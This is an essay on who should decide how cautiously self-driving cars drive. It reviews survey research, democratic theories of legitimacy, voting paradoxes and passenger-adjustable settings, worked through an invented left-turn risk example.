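Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that the website had forced people to discriminate by making them choose a victim. In a 2020 study they repeated the comparison with 2,352 British and American participants. When participants had only two choices, 96.1 per cent would save children over elderly people. When they could also choose to treat both equally, only 22.2 per cent favoured the children. However, the equality option was the only one that didn't mention killing, so some people may have thought it meant nobody would die.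 After Bigman and Gray changed the wording, 38.8 per cent favoured the children.

The evidence that people prefer to save more lives is less clear. Paulo and colleagues report that 81.6 per cent still chose this in the reworded study and 17.9 per cent chose equality. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, examined the supplementary data and thinks Paulo and colleagues swapped the two figures. They also say that people preferred equality in every category except obedience to the law, which fits Hölzer's reading better than their own. But 60 per cent chose to save more lives in the first version, even with the equality option available. Until someone settles this, it's unsafe to cite these studies as proof that most people want cars to minimise deaths.

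Awad and colleagues replied that the website had let 585,531 visitors use sliders to correct the preferences it inferred from their choices. More than 99 per cent moved at least one slider, but the strong preferences remained strong. Paulo and colleagues point out that people may not like to contradict choices they have just made. "Equal" can also mean flipping a coin or ignoring who the people are. Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, found that people mostly want the car to be impartial, and that they prefer it to do this by taking no action rather than by choosing at random.

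Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl studied situations closer to ordinary driving in *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of everyday traffic and asked how a self-driving car should drive when moving away from one road user may bring it closer to another. People considered more than avoiding collisions, and were willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of others. This suggests that the social dilemma may be milder when the stake is a small risk instead of certain death. Of the studies of driving behaviour, this one is the closest to the left turn, but it measured how people want risk to be shared out, not how much risk they would accept for speed.

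### Filtering the answers

Few defenders of preference surveys would program the cars to follow the raw answers. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a procedure for deciding which answers should count. The name comes from John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public and the result is a policy.

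Researchers first discard answers that change with the wording or order of the questions, make sure that people understood the facts and had time to think, and check that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. For example, Savulescu and colleagues note that fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women in surveys say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90 per cent of those who receive the diagnosis do so. But researchers cannot automatically use behaviour to correct a survey, because women who would continue the pregnancy are probably less likely to take the test.

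A group of policymakers, experts and members of the public then tests the surviving preferences against the main moral theories. The group gives a preference more weight in shaping policy when more theories support it. Utilitarians, contractualists and Kantians would all refuse to favour women over men, so the group would reject that preference however popular it was. Most people want to save the larger number, and utilitarians and contractualists agree, so the group would adopt that preference even though a strict egalitarian might toss a coin.

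Savulescu and colleagues make a good case against leaving the public out. Moral theories also rest on intuitions, those of a few philosophers, and experiments have found that question order and wording sway philosophers too. Ignoring the public, they argue, would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They add that, in a democracy, public support is itself a reason for a policy, though not a conclusive one.

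Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, adopt this method and add human rights as a tie-breaker. Hölzer summarises how they apply this to age. The Moral Machine's visitors favoured the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred equal treatment when they could choose it. Utilitarians would favour the young, while Kantians would forbid doing so. Since neither public opinion nor moral theory settles the question, Paulo and Kirchmair turn to the right not to suffer discrimination and conclude that cars should ignore age.

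Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the reply as a doctoral student, is sympathetic but finds two weaknesses. The right to equal treatment largely repeats a moral principle that the Kantians already contributed, so it may not be an independent tie-breaker. It can also rule out a policy without showing which of the others to choose.

He also objects that the surveys ask about choices the cars can't make. Current systems can't reliably detect a person's age, sex or social status, and sometimes can't even count the people in front of them. He thinks a car facing a crash should normally brake. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping already allows such a car to swerve only if doing so is at least as safe as braking, hits nobody else and doesn't force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

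Braking is a sensible answer to many crash dilemmas, but it doesn't settle the trade-off between safety and mobility. A car approaching an obscured crosswalk has to set its speed before there is anyone to brake for. If Hölzer is right, researchers have mostly studied the questions where public preferences matter least.

In the left-turn case, the filter would remove the answers of people who misunderstood the odds, but the moral theories would still conflict over whether to allow every turn, some or none. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for resolving such conflicts, although they suggest giving more weight to theories that match public opinion. Human rights don't help much here, because no charter specifies whether an injury is worth 60,000 hours of travel or 600,000.

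The method has nevertheless gained supporters. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) argue that in health policy it can produce more legitimate decisions than a referendum, because a yes-or-no vote doesn't show people's reasons or the conditions they would attach. According to a job notice posted by Bauer (2026), a national research programme in Singapore is now named after the method and covers artificial intelligence as well as medicine.

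### Prejudice and double standards

Himmelreich doubts that social science can supply a complete answer, partly because preferences can be discriminatory. In a study published in 2015, Tara Goddard, Kimberly Kahn and Arlie Adkins tested for such discrimination among drivers in Portland, Oregon. They had three Black men and three white men, dressed alike, try to cross at the same marked crosswalk, and they recorded 173 drivers. The Black men waited 32 per cent longer than the white men, and about twice as many cars passed them before one stopped.

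Few of those drivers would have said in a survey that they wanted to yield less to Black pedestrians. The bias appeared in their behaviour, so it is a particular danger when relying on revealed preferences or training fleets to imitate human drivers. A company that set its cars to match how people drive would copy the bias into every vehicle.

Savulescu and colleagues can reply that their screening exists to catch such preferences, and that reply works for race. But the screeners need a moral standard to tell a prejudice from a legitimate preference, and the survey can't provide one. They will disagree about less obvious cases. If residents of a quiet suburb want slow cars on their own streets and fast ones on the main road through a poorer district, some screeners would call that a preference about traffic and others would call it unfair.

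Himmelreich also objects that people approve of rules they wouldn't follow, as Bonnefon and colleagues found with the self-sacrificing car. This isn't necessarily hypocritical. A person may vote for a tax she would never pay voluntarily, because the vote binds everyone else too. That suggests programming the cars according to what people want as citizens rather than as customers.

That doesn't work for the self-sacrificing car, though, because the same people who thought the sacrifice was right also opposed a law requiring it, and wouldn't buy a car that made it. A researcher who reports "what the public wants" has to decide which of these answers to use. Krügel and Uhl's results give some hope that the conflict is smaller for everyday risks, but a passenger who thinks a taxi should take the detour might still choose one that turns left.

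### Three policies from the same answers

Himmelreich also objects that surveys show disagreement but don't resolve it. Even informed and unprejudiced people will give different answers, and someone has to combine those answers into one setting for the cars.

Suppose a city asks nine residents how many hours of travel time the left turn must save per expected injury before the cars may make it. The invented answers, from least to most cautious, are 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 100,000, 300,000, 450,000 and 8 million. As before, the turn saves about 62,000 hours per injury at the hard junctions and 556,000 at the easy ones.

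| Way of combining the answers | Hours required per injury | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 50,000 | Turn left everywhere |
| Lowest figure that satisfies two-thirds of residents | 100,000 | Turn left at easy junctions only |
| Mean | 1 million | Never turn left |

All nine residents answered honestly, and the city can justify any of the three policies from their answers.

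The mean is the easiest to criticise. One resident's 8 million accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total, and anyone who knew that the city would use the mean could exaggerate to get her way. The mean also depends on how the city phrases the question. If the survey had asked how many injuries people would accept per million hours saved, the same nine opinions would run from 100 down to 0.125, with a mean of about 27, or one injury per 37,000 hours. The cars would then turn left everywhere.

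The median doesn't change when the question is reversed, and the cautious residents can't move it by exaggerating. But it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel or who bears the risk. The resident who said 8 million may be the motorcyclist who passes a hard junction every day, and the median would be the same if she had said 60,000.

A two-thirds rule gives her more protection only because the city has made the detour the default. At the hard junctions, five of the nine residents would allow the left turn and four would not, so neither side has two-thirds. The cars go round the block if allowing the turn requires two-thirds, but turn left if forbidding it does. Asking more people would give the city a better estimate of how the residents divide, but the city would still have to decide which side needs the larger majority.

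## The case for a political procedure

Suppose the city stops surveying its nine residents and lets an elected council decide. The council publishes the injury figures, holds hearings and votes that the cars may turn left only where this saves at least 200,000 hours per expected injury. The resident who asked for 8 million hours still thinks the number is far too low, and the one who asked for 10,000 thinks it is far too high. Supporters of a political procedure believe the council has given both residents a reason to comply that no philosopher or pollster could, because it has the right to decide for the city.

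### Himmelreich's argument

Himmelreich starts from the premise that the choice is collective. Whether to eat meat is a question about one's own conduct and belongs to moral philosophy, but how a country should regulate meat is a question about policies and institutions, and the answer binds people who would have chosen differently. He thinks writers on self-driving cars have mostly asked what an individual should do, although a fleet's driving style is more like a regulation than a personal habit. Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022) note in *The politics of autonomous vehicles* that developers themselves often call the rules they write for their cars a "driving policy".

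Himmelreich's next premise is reasonable pluralism, which means that informed and well-meaning residents will keep disagreeing about the exchange rate. A regulator therefore can't wait for more research to make everyone agree. He suggests that this variety of values may even be worth cherishing.

Himmelreich adds that individuals have a claim to decide for themselves, within reasonable limits. Even if everyone thought eating meat was wrong, whether the law should ban it would be a separate question. For self-driving cars, this favours letting passengers adjust some settings. But a motorcyclist in the oncoming lane also has a claim to run her own life, and Himmelreich says that people who make decisions for others should try to decide as those others would.

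The last premise is that only some bodies have the authority to bind other people. A private company couldn't ban meat, even in a country where everyone agreed that eating it was wrong. Stilgoe and Mladenović give the example of a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. They attribute her death to choices by Uber's managers and engineers about how to balance false positives, in which a car reacts to a harmless object, against false negatives, in which it fails to react to a real danger. A car that reacts to fewer doubtful objects gives a smoother ride but more often fails to react to a person. Uber's staff may have chosen this balance badly, but on Himmelreich's view, even if they had chosen it well, their right to choose it would still be in question.

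He concludes that corporations should democratise decisions that affect basic goods such as liberty, safety and opportunity, through government regulation, the participation of affected groups, or public deliberation. This conclusion is so loose that a company could claim to have followed it after appointing an advisory panel and ignoring its advice. The premises support having some authorised decision-maker outside the company, but they don't support a particular decision-maker or voting method.

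Himmelreich wants political philosophy in addition to moral philosophy. He was less clear about this in 2018, when he wrote that autonomous vehicles "pose primarily a political problem, not a moral one". Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, objected that a society might collectively favour immoral principles, and that this would be a moral reason to reject them. Keeling accepts that the rules for cars need broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough to make them right. Himmelreich's 2020 article is compatible with this, because a council that decides how cautious the cars should be still needs moral arguments to debate.

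### Serving the community's ends

In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez separate politics from morality more sharply than Himmelreich does. They think moral questions are about what I should do, given that other people's interests matter in their own right, while political questions are about what we should do, given our ends and means. On their view, a political decision is good if it serves the community's ends, such as security, freedom and well-being, in the order the community ranks them. They call this view political minimalism because it doesn't prescribe any community's ends.

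A regulator who took this approach to the left turn would begin with how the country ranks safety relative to freedom of movement. She would treat moral opinions, including survey results, as facts about the society, not as instructions. She would then choose the threshold that best served the country's goals and impose it on every company, so that all the country's self-driving cars drove as a single fleet. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues oppose letting each firm write its own "code of ethics" or letting buyers pay for a car that favors its occupants. To learn more about the public's values, they would use consensus conferences, in which citizens question experts and try to agree on what serves the public good.

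Some writers argue that self-driving cars need moral rules as well as legal ones because laws are too rigid for the road. A car that strictly followed the law might stop abruptly behind a fallen branch rather than cross a double yellow line, and another vehicle might then hit it. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues reply that many legal systems already excuse breaking a law when obeying it would do more harm, so lawyers can extend that principle to cars.

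They themselves propose that the law should usually give priority to the safety of pedestrians, who are the weaker party. They say this favours nobody, because all of us can walk one day and go by car the next. But some residents never ride in a robotaxi, and some hardly ever walk. Stilgoe and Mladenović report that since 2000 American roads have become safer for drivers and more dangerous for pedestrians, so risks can also move in opposite directions for the two groups. Priority for pedestrians may still be a good policy, but some people would gain more from it than others.

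A larger difficulty is finding out what the community's ends are. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues call this mainly an empirical matter and leave it to others, but the nine residents disagree about how to rank those ends. Political minimalism doesn't strictly require a vote, since Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues allow that a person thinking alone could answer a political question. An unelected official who read the country's priorities correctly would make good decisions by their standard, but someone who lost out under one of those decisions could still dispute the official's right to make it.

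### Reasons that everyone can share

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, address that complaint with an idea from John Rawls. Citizens of a free country hold different religions and philosophies, and a law that rests on only one of these gives people who hold the others no reason to accept it. Lawmakers should therefore argue from commitments that all reasonable citizens share, even if their deeper reasons for holding them differ. Rawls called this way of arguing public reason and the shared commitments an overlapping consensus.

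A regulator following Brändle and Schmidt would first establish which commitments people share, using existing law, social research and philosophical argument. For the left turn, she might find that people have a right to move about, that nobody may impose a serious health risk on someone else, and that whoever brings a fast and heavy machine onto the road should bear more of the danger than a cyclist does. These commitments conflict, so she would try different ways of reconciling them, and she could revise any of them. One version might require the detour at every junction, and another might allow the turn where it saves a lot of time and the risk is widely spread. She would adopt the most plausible version overall and reopen the question when new arguments or evidence appeared.

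Like Savulescu and colleagues, Brändle and Schmidt adapt a collective form of reflective equilibrium, but they use it to find reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept. A survey such as the Moral Machine can help show what people share, but Brändle and Schmidt warn that a majority of its answers is not enough to legitimise a political decision.

They also think that laws based on shared reasons last longer. A compromise between rival camps tends to collapse when one of them gains power. Some rules don't survive a change of government, such as the distributional weights that the Biden administration introduced and the Trump administration soon revoked. Engineers design cars years in advance, so they have a practical interest in rules that last.

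The main weakness of public reason is that shared commitments may be too few or too vague to yield a number. In that case, Brändle and Schmidt would fall back on holding self-driving cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. This settles very little about the left turn, because traffic law lets drivers judge how large a gap in oncoming traffic they need. A company under the same law would choose for its whole fleet, as Waymo did when it made its cars more assertive. Brändle and Schmidt find this fallback unsatisfying, partly because software could follow better rules than people can.

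Brändle and Schmidt also consider a ban on self-driving cars. If citizens couldn't agree even on what counts as a responsible human driver, nobody could license a car by comparison with one. If the cars ran on purely utilitarian principles, a committed Kantian might feel unable to use them, and would lose more and more of her mobility as they became common. Brändle and Schmidt doubt that a society would hold back the technology for such reasons, but they think a ban deserves more debate.

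The two approaches differ most when a majority wants something that a minority can't accept. Suppose most residents ride in robotaxis and rank speed well above safety. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues would let the regulator follow that ranking, and they note that some countries have ranked freedom above security in their gun laws. Brändle and Schmidt would require the regulator to justify the policy to the motorcyclist from commitments the motorcyclist shares, and it wouldn't be enough that most people want fast cars. Their approach is fairer to the minority, but the regulator may never settle on an acceptable level of risk. One could combine the two by using shared reasons to exclude some policies and a vote to choose among the rest, though the people who lose the vote would still need a reason to accept the result.

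### Why the losing side should comply

Jeremy Waldron, who defended the right to do wrong, finds that reason in disagreement itself. He starts from the facts that citizens feel the need for a common decision and disagree about what it should be, as Latham-Gambi summarises in *The Circumstances of Politics*. The residents need one policy because they use the same junctions. They could get one by letting a single person rule, but a majority vote gives each person's view equal weight. Waldron calls this "a way of respecting persons", quoted by Eisgruber (2002) in *Democracy and Disagreement*, and not just a convenient way to get people to act together. The resident who wanted 8 million hours lost the vote, but her judgement counted as much as anyone else's.

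Waldron also argues that larger groups decide more wisely. *The Dignity of Legislation*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, traces part of this argument to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If nine people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of them will be right about 73 per cent of the time. That falls to about 27 per cent if each has only a 40 per cent chance. Residents who get their news about robotaxis from the same few reports don't judge independently, so the calculation only weakly supports trusting a city's vote.

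Thomas Christiano gives equality a larger role. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see, a principle he calls public equality. People disagree about what justice requires, so no policy on left turns will strike everyone as treating them equally. But everyone can see whether they had an equal say in choosing the policy. Christiano therefore thinks democracy is just in itself, not only because of its results. He derives basic liberal rights and a minimum income from the same principle.

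Christiano thinks equal votes are especially suitable when people have roughly equal stakes. The stakes are unequal in the left-turn case, where the motorcyclist risks her life and the passenger gains 40 seconds. He could reply that stakes should be roughly equal across the whole system of laws, schools, courts and public services, where residents' interests are interdependent, rather than on every issue. That reply is fair for a city council that decides many things, but less convincing for a one-off referendum on left turns.

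David Estlund doubts that equality is enough. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he concludes that democratic decisions bind people partly because democracy tends to make better decisions than chance. If a fair chance to affect the outcome were all that mattered, he argues, the council could flip a coin, which treats everyone equally and costs much less than an election. Most people would think this a terrible way to set a safety rule, because they expect citizens' views to contain some intelligence.

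Estlund argues that this doesn't justify rule by experts, because knowing best doesn't entitle anyone to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People can reasonably doubt that a supposed expert knows best. The justification for someone's power has to be acceptable from every point of view except those disqualified by something like viciousness or the belief that one race should rule another. Estlund thinks democracy is the procedure most likely to reach good decisions among those that pass this test.

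Estlund compares a political procedure to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a convicted prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong, and a neighbour may not punish someone whom the jury acquitted. The verdict binds them because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth, even though a particular verdict may be mistaken. Few people consented to this system, but Estlund thinks it would have been wrong to refuse, and that a wrongful refusal doesn't release anyone from the duty to obey. Likewise, a company that thinks the council's 200,000 hours is too cautious would have to program its cars to comply with that figure while it argued for a lower one.

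### Five conditions for a legitimate threshold

These theories rest on different foundations but have similar practical implications. Five conditions for a legitimate risk threshold follow from them.

The decision-makers need authorisation, since neither expertise nor ownership of the fleet gives anyone the right to make binding decisions for a city. They should give public reasons, because people can't otherwise tell whether the justification is one they could accept. They should hear the people exposed to the risk, whose judgement deserves respect and who may know things about a junction that the engineers don't. They have to protect minorities, because a majority that strips some residents of equal standing loses its claim to obedience. Finally, they need the power to revise the threshold, because Estlund's procedure is fallible and needs a way to correct mistakes. Revision also gets harder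 with time, since, as Stilgoe and Mladenović recall from David Collingridge's dilemma, a technology becomes harder to steer as we learn more about its effects.

Now suppose an opinion poll and the city council both arrive at 200,000 hours.

| Condition | What the council can do | What happens in a poll |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised decision-makers | Decide under powers set by law and face the voters afterwards | Respondents give opinions, and nobody has appointed them to decide |
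| Public reasons | Publish its evidence and defend 200,000 against other figures | Researchers count the answers, usually without the reasons behind them |
| A hearing for those exposed | Take evidence from motorcyclists and people who live near hard junctions | They take part only if the sample includes them |
| Protection of minorities | Limit the risk at any one junction, whatever most residents want | Each answer counts once, however much risk the person bears |
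| Power to revise | Change the figure as injury records come in | The result stands until someone pays for another poll |

The cars would drive the same way under either figure, but someone who objects has more recourse against the council. A motorcyclist who thinks 200,000 is too low can demand the council's reasons, challenge them in court and campaign against its members. If a company took its figure from the poll, the company could only tell her that most people disagree with her. The poll still has value, since it may represent the city better than a council that few people voted for, and the council would be wise to read it.

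Real decisions meet the conditions to different degrees. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, it acted under state law and left room to lift the ban, so it did fairly well on authority and revision. It did worse on public reasons, because its spokesman didn't say what rate of incursions would be low enough.

### Who votes on the voting rule?

A critic can object that legitimacy is also a contested moral idea. In *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, Estlund observes that Waldron's emphasis on disagreement also counts against theories of authority that rely on a shared public idea of legitimacy. People disagree about procedures as well as policies, so if every disagreement calls for a vote, they also have to vote on which voting procedure to use.

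Of the nine residents, the five who would allow the left turn at hard junctions want a simple majority to decide, and the other four want to require two-thirds. Suppose they vote on which rule to use. The five win if that vote needs only a simple majority, but not if it needs two-thirds. The residents would therefore need another rule to decide how that vote works, and so on without end.

The regress has to stop at a claim about what people owe one another that doesn't itself depend on a vote. Christiano openly stops it at public equality. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider worried that this principle was too controversial and sectarian for courts to enforce. Christiano replied that it demands only democracy, basic liberal rights and an economic minimum, and that advanced liberal democracies already show a kind of agreement on these. Estlund stops the regress by disqualifying some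 objections, though he leaves open exactly what disqualifies a view.

The objection succeeds against anyone who hopes that politics can avoid moral theory altogether, but it is weaker against Himmelreich, who wanted to keep both. Keeling points out that laws against theft and murder are widely accepted even though they rest partly on moral arguments, so a moral premise need not make a law divisive. Many people who would never agree that an injury is worth 200,000 hours of travel can agree that each adult should have an equal say in the city's rules. The political approach needs only that less disputed premise and a constitution or custom that fixes the voting rule before residents know which side it will favour.

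### Bad decisions and captured ones

A legitimate procedure can still produce a foolish or cruel policy. Defenders of procedures accept this, and Estlund uses the example of a jury to explain why people should often comply anyway. His explanation depends on democracy doing better than chance. Hall argues in a dissertation that real democracies choose the right policy no more often than chance would. If Hall is right, Estlund's argument for obeying them fails, but Waldron's and Christiano's would be unaffected because they rest on equality.

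Estlund replies to complaints about ignorant voters that parents also do badly when pollsters quiz them about raising healthy and educated children, yet may still make good decisions. He also refuses to lower the standard just because people may not meet it. That is reasonable for a moral standard, but a city that wants its threshold to bind people needs evidence that its own procedure works. It could compare the council's injury forecasts with the injuries that later occurred, which would be easier for left turns than for most laws.

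Companies may also capture the procedure. In the original example, the left turn saves about 4 million hours a year, worth almost $90 million at the Department of Transportation's value of $21.80 an hour. If the company could recover a tenth of that in fares, it would have nearly $9 million a year at stake and good reason to hire lobbyists. The roughly 36 people the turns will injure each year can't organise in response, because nobody knows yet who they are. Motorcyclists' clubs and pedestrian groups can speak for some of them, but usually with less money.

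This is a strong reason to insist that the people exposed to the risk be heard and that the council publish its reasons, since published reasons make a bought decision easier to spot. It doesn't justify leaving the choice with the company, which would then get the policy it wanted without lobbying anyone. But it means that a council that meets the five conditions only on paper may have little more authority than the firm it regulates.

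### When majorities go round in circles

Even honest and well-informed voters may have no majority view. If they disagree only about how much risk to accept, and each person likes a policy less the further it is from her favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. But there may be no such winner if voters must also decide who will bear the risk.

Suppose the city has an eastern and a western district, and three voters choose between never turning left, turning left everywhere, and turning left only in the east.

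| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern resident | Never | Everywhere | East only |
| Commuter | Everywhere | East only | Never |
| Western resident | East only | Never | Everywhere |

Each ranking makes sense. The eastern resident wants no turns, but if there are any, she wants the west to share the danger. The commuter wants to save as much time as possible. The western resident likes saving time on trips to the east but would give that up to keep the turns off her own streets.

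The eastern and western residents prefer "never" to "everywhere", so "never" wins by two votes to one. The eastern resident and the commuter prefer "everywhere" to "east only". But the commuter and the western resident prefer "east only" to "never". Whichever policy the city adopts, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative.

The result then depends on the order of the votes, so a chair who knows the three voters' rankings can get any result she likes, even if they all vote honestly. If she first puts "never" against "everywhere" and then puts the winner against "east only", the city allows turns only in the east. If she starts with "everywhere" against "east only", the city allows no turns, and if she starts with "east only" against "never", it allows turns everywhere.

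Keeling treats turning individual rankings into a collective one as only part of the problem facing designers of self-driving cars, but that part is hard. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of modest conditions for every possible set of voters. A survey would not solve this, since polling these three people would produce the same circle. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues hope to avoid the problem by serving the general ends of the community instead of adding up individual preferences. But citizens who rank safety, speed and fairness differently can produce the same circle among ends.

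Under the conditions for a legitimate threshold, the council has to protect minorities and give public reasons. It may therefore have to drop "east only", because the eastern resident could not accept "the danger will fall on somebody else" as a reason. "Never" would then beat "everywhere" by two votes to one. But if traffic engineers found that the eastern junctions were safer, the council would have a good reason to keep the option, and the circle would return. The conditions would still help, because fixing the order of votes in advance at least stops the chair from choosing the winner, and a later council can reconsider.

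### Risks that no vote can justify

Some policies would wrong people however many residents voted for them. Christiano thinks democratic authority ends when an assembly knowingly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights. The assembly's decisions bind people because they express everyone's equality, so a decision that plainly denies someone's equality lacks that authority. Even a small violation can be enough. In his example, a legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two, and he thinks a court could rightly overturn this. A council that sent the riskiest driving through one district because it thought less of the people there would lose its authority for the same reason.

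Waldron is more reluctant to hand such cases to judges. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he considers a society whose members are committed to rights but disagree about what those rights are. A court that overrules the legislature in such a society also takes sides in a dispute among reasonable people. But in an extract titled *Waldron on Democracy*, he says that democratic theorists shouldn't be nonchalant about what majorities do to individual rights, since many of those rights rest on the same respect for people's moral agency as democracy does. Christiano treats the role of courts as mainly an empirical question about whether they reliably strike down clear violations and leave other laws alone, and he isn't sure that American courts do.

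Brändle and Schmidt think that self-driving cars affect the rights to life and bodily integrity, so every threshold has some bearing on rights. But a right strong enough to forbid a one-in-10-million chance of injury would also forbid human drivers from turning left. A more workable right would limit the total risk that anyone may impose on one person. Suppose the limit is a one-in-2,000 chance of injury a year. The motorcyclist who encounters ten average left turns a day, and bears all their risk, has about a one-in-2,700 chance, which is within the limit. If all ten turns are at hard junctions, her chance is about one in 1,500, which is above the limit, and the council would have to reroute some of the cars even if every other resident voted against it.

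## The case for leaving the choice to passengers and companies

A council that votes on the left turn sets one risk threshold for the whole city. Human drivers have always differed in how much risk they accept, and software could preserve those differences if each passenger chose how her own car drives. The night worker could ride home quickly, the parent could take the detour, and the nine residents would no longer have to agree on how much risk to accept to save time.

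There is also a practical reason to let passengers choose. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) point out that no driving style suits everyone, and that a passenger may feel insecure in a technically safe car if its style doesn't match her own. They add that most driving systems come with preset parameters.

### From an ethical knob to a dial

Philosophers first debated passenger control in connection with crash dilemmas. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), a review article, describes an "ethical knob" that would let passengers, rather than the manufacturer, decide how their car resolves such a dilemma. An article in Quartz defends the idea by comparing this choice to a cancer patient's decision whether to have chemotherapy, and argues that designers who make such a personal decision for passengers risk "paternalism by design". *Customizable Ethics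 Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020) also favours letting users choose, partly because there would be fewer cases in which a machine does harm and nobody is responsible.

Letting passengers choose has some popular support. IEET's *Here’s a Terrible Idea*, which opposes adjustable settings, cites a survey in which 44 per cent of respondents wanted a personal setting and 12 per cent wanted the manufacturer to decide.

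Unlike a patient's choice of chemotherapy, a passenger's choice of car settings can endanger other people. Suppose the residents of a town walk half the time and ride half the time, and that in each crash dilemma a selfish car kills two pedestrians to save its one passenger. Each rider is safer with a selfish car, whatever the others choose. But if everyone has one, twice as many people die in these crashes as would if every car sacrificed its passenger, so everyone's risk doubles. This is the social dilemma of the self-sacrificing car again, and Savulescu and colleagues expect people to program their cars to save their own families or people like themselves. Some evidence suggests buyers would be less selfish. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, most British respondents wanted cars that would save either the most lives or their family members, although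 Japanese respondents answered very differently.

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović considers a third option, giving cars neither a personal nor a mandatory setting for dilemmas. Like Hölzer's rule of braking, this could work for the tunnel case, but it wouldn't determine how fast a car should approach an obscured crosswalk.

In *No Wheel but a Dial* (2022), Himmelreich considers who should decide how a self-driving car drives. He concludes that the existing arguments for passenger settings and for mandatory ones both fail, but he uses them to work out what a good scheme would have to achieve. He then proposes a passenger setting that he thinks would achieve it. The proposal fits the emphasis on human agency in his 2020 article. On everyday roads, a dial could control how large a gap in traffic the car waits for, how fast it approaches a crosswalk or whether it takes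 a short cut past a school. Someone other than the passenger would still have to set the dial's limits.

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, proposes a hybrid in which the rules mandate a default and give users limited control over it. He draws on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. People often keep the setting they start with. If eight in ten passengers never touch the dial, the default determines most of the risk a fleet creates, and the range of the dial matters less. The two proposals are compatible, but Formosa's makes it clearer that whoever sets the default would hold most of the power.

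### What passengers can choose now

Tesla has come closest to selling such a dial. In October 2025 it added a profile called Mad Max to Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system. Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than the next fastest profile. Tesla also offered a slow profile called Sloth. Within weeks, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked the company for information about Mad Max. The driver must supervise the system and remains responsible for obeying the law.

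In practice the system has sometimes broken the law. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that, in a Belgian road-safety group's tests around Brussels, the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30-kilometre-an-hour zones tested and attempted to pass cyclists where this was illegal. These rules protect people outside the car, who cannot change its settings.

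Robotaxi passengers have had more control over the cabin than over the driving. Riders in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) describe adjusting the temperature, choosing the music and opening the windows, and some felt the car was their own. But when Waymo made its cars more assertive, it decided for the fleet.

### When one passenger chooses the faster setting

Suppose a robotaxi has a "standard" setting, which turns left only at easy junctions, and a "brisk" setting, which also turns left at hard ones. The earlier figures imply one injury per 5.6 million left turns at hard junctions. A passenger who passes two hard junctions every day switches to brisk. Assume that three-quarters of the people injured in these turns are outside her car.

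| Effect over a year | Passenger | People outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time saved | 8 hours | None |
| Added chance of an injury | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The brisk setting saves about 62,000 hours per injury if we count everyone's injuries, but about 247,000 if the passenger counts only her own. She might therefore agree with the council that preventing an injury is worth 200,000 hours and still choose brisk, because she leaves out the three-quarters of injuries that happen to other people.

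The city could charge her for the risk to others. The charge would be about 3 cents a turn, using the Department of Transportation's value for an average injury. The 40 seconds she saves are worth 24 cents, so she would pay the charge and keep the setting. She would then be taking the motorcyclist's injuries into account, but the motorcyclist would still bear the risk without having agreed to it, and the money would go to the city.

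The dial's fastest setting should therefore be no faster than the threshold for all injuries allows, which at 200,000 hours rules out the hard junctions. Passengers could have more freedom to choose slower settings, since these mostly protect other people. However, a car that hesitates too long holds up the queue behind it.

A contractualist might demand a limit on the total risk to any one person, which is harder to build into a dial. If the limit is again a one-in-2,000 chance of injury a year, and the motorcyclist again bears all the risk of the turns she encounters, she can encounter seven hard turns a day but not eight. Seven passengers could have the brisk setting on her route, but the eighth would have to take the detour, even though the eighth request was no more dangerous than the others. A passenger can't know how many others have already chosen brisk, so somebody who can see the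 whole fleet has to control the range, and somebody has to choose the setting for empty cars.

### Why companies might choose well

The company that runs the fleet collects data from every car, including near misses as well as crashes. Its engineers can simulate a new driving style before releasing it, and if a junction proves dangerous, they can change how every car handles it. A regulator learns about most of this later, often from the company.

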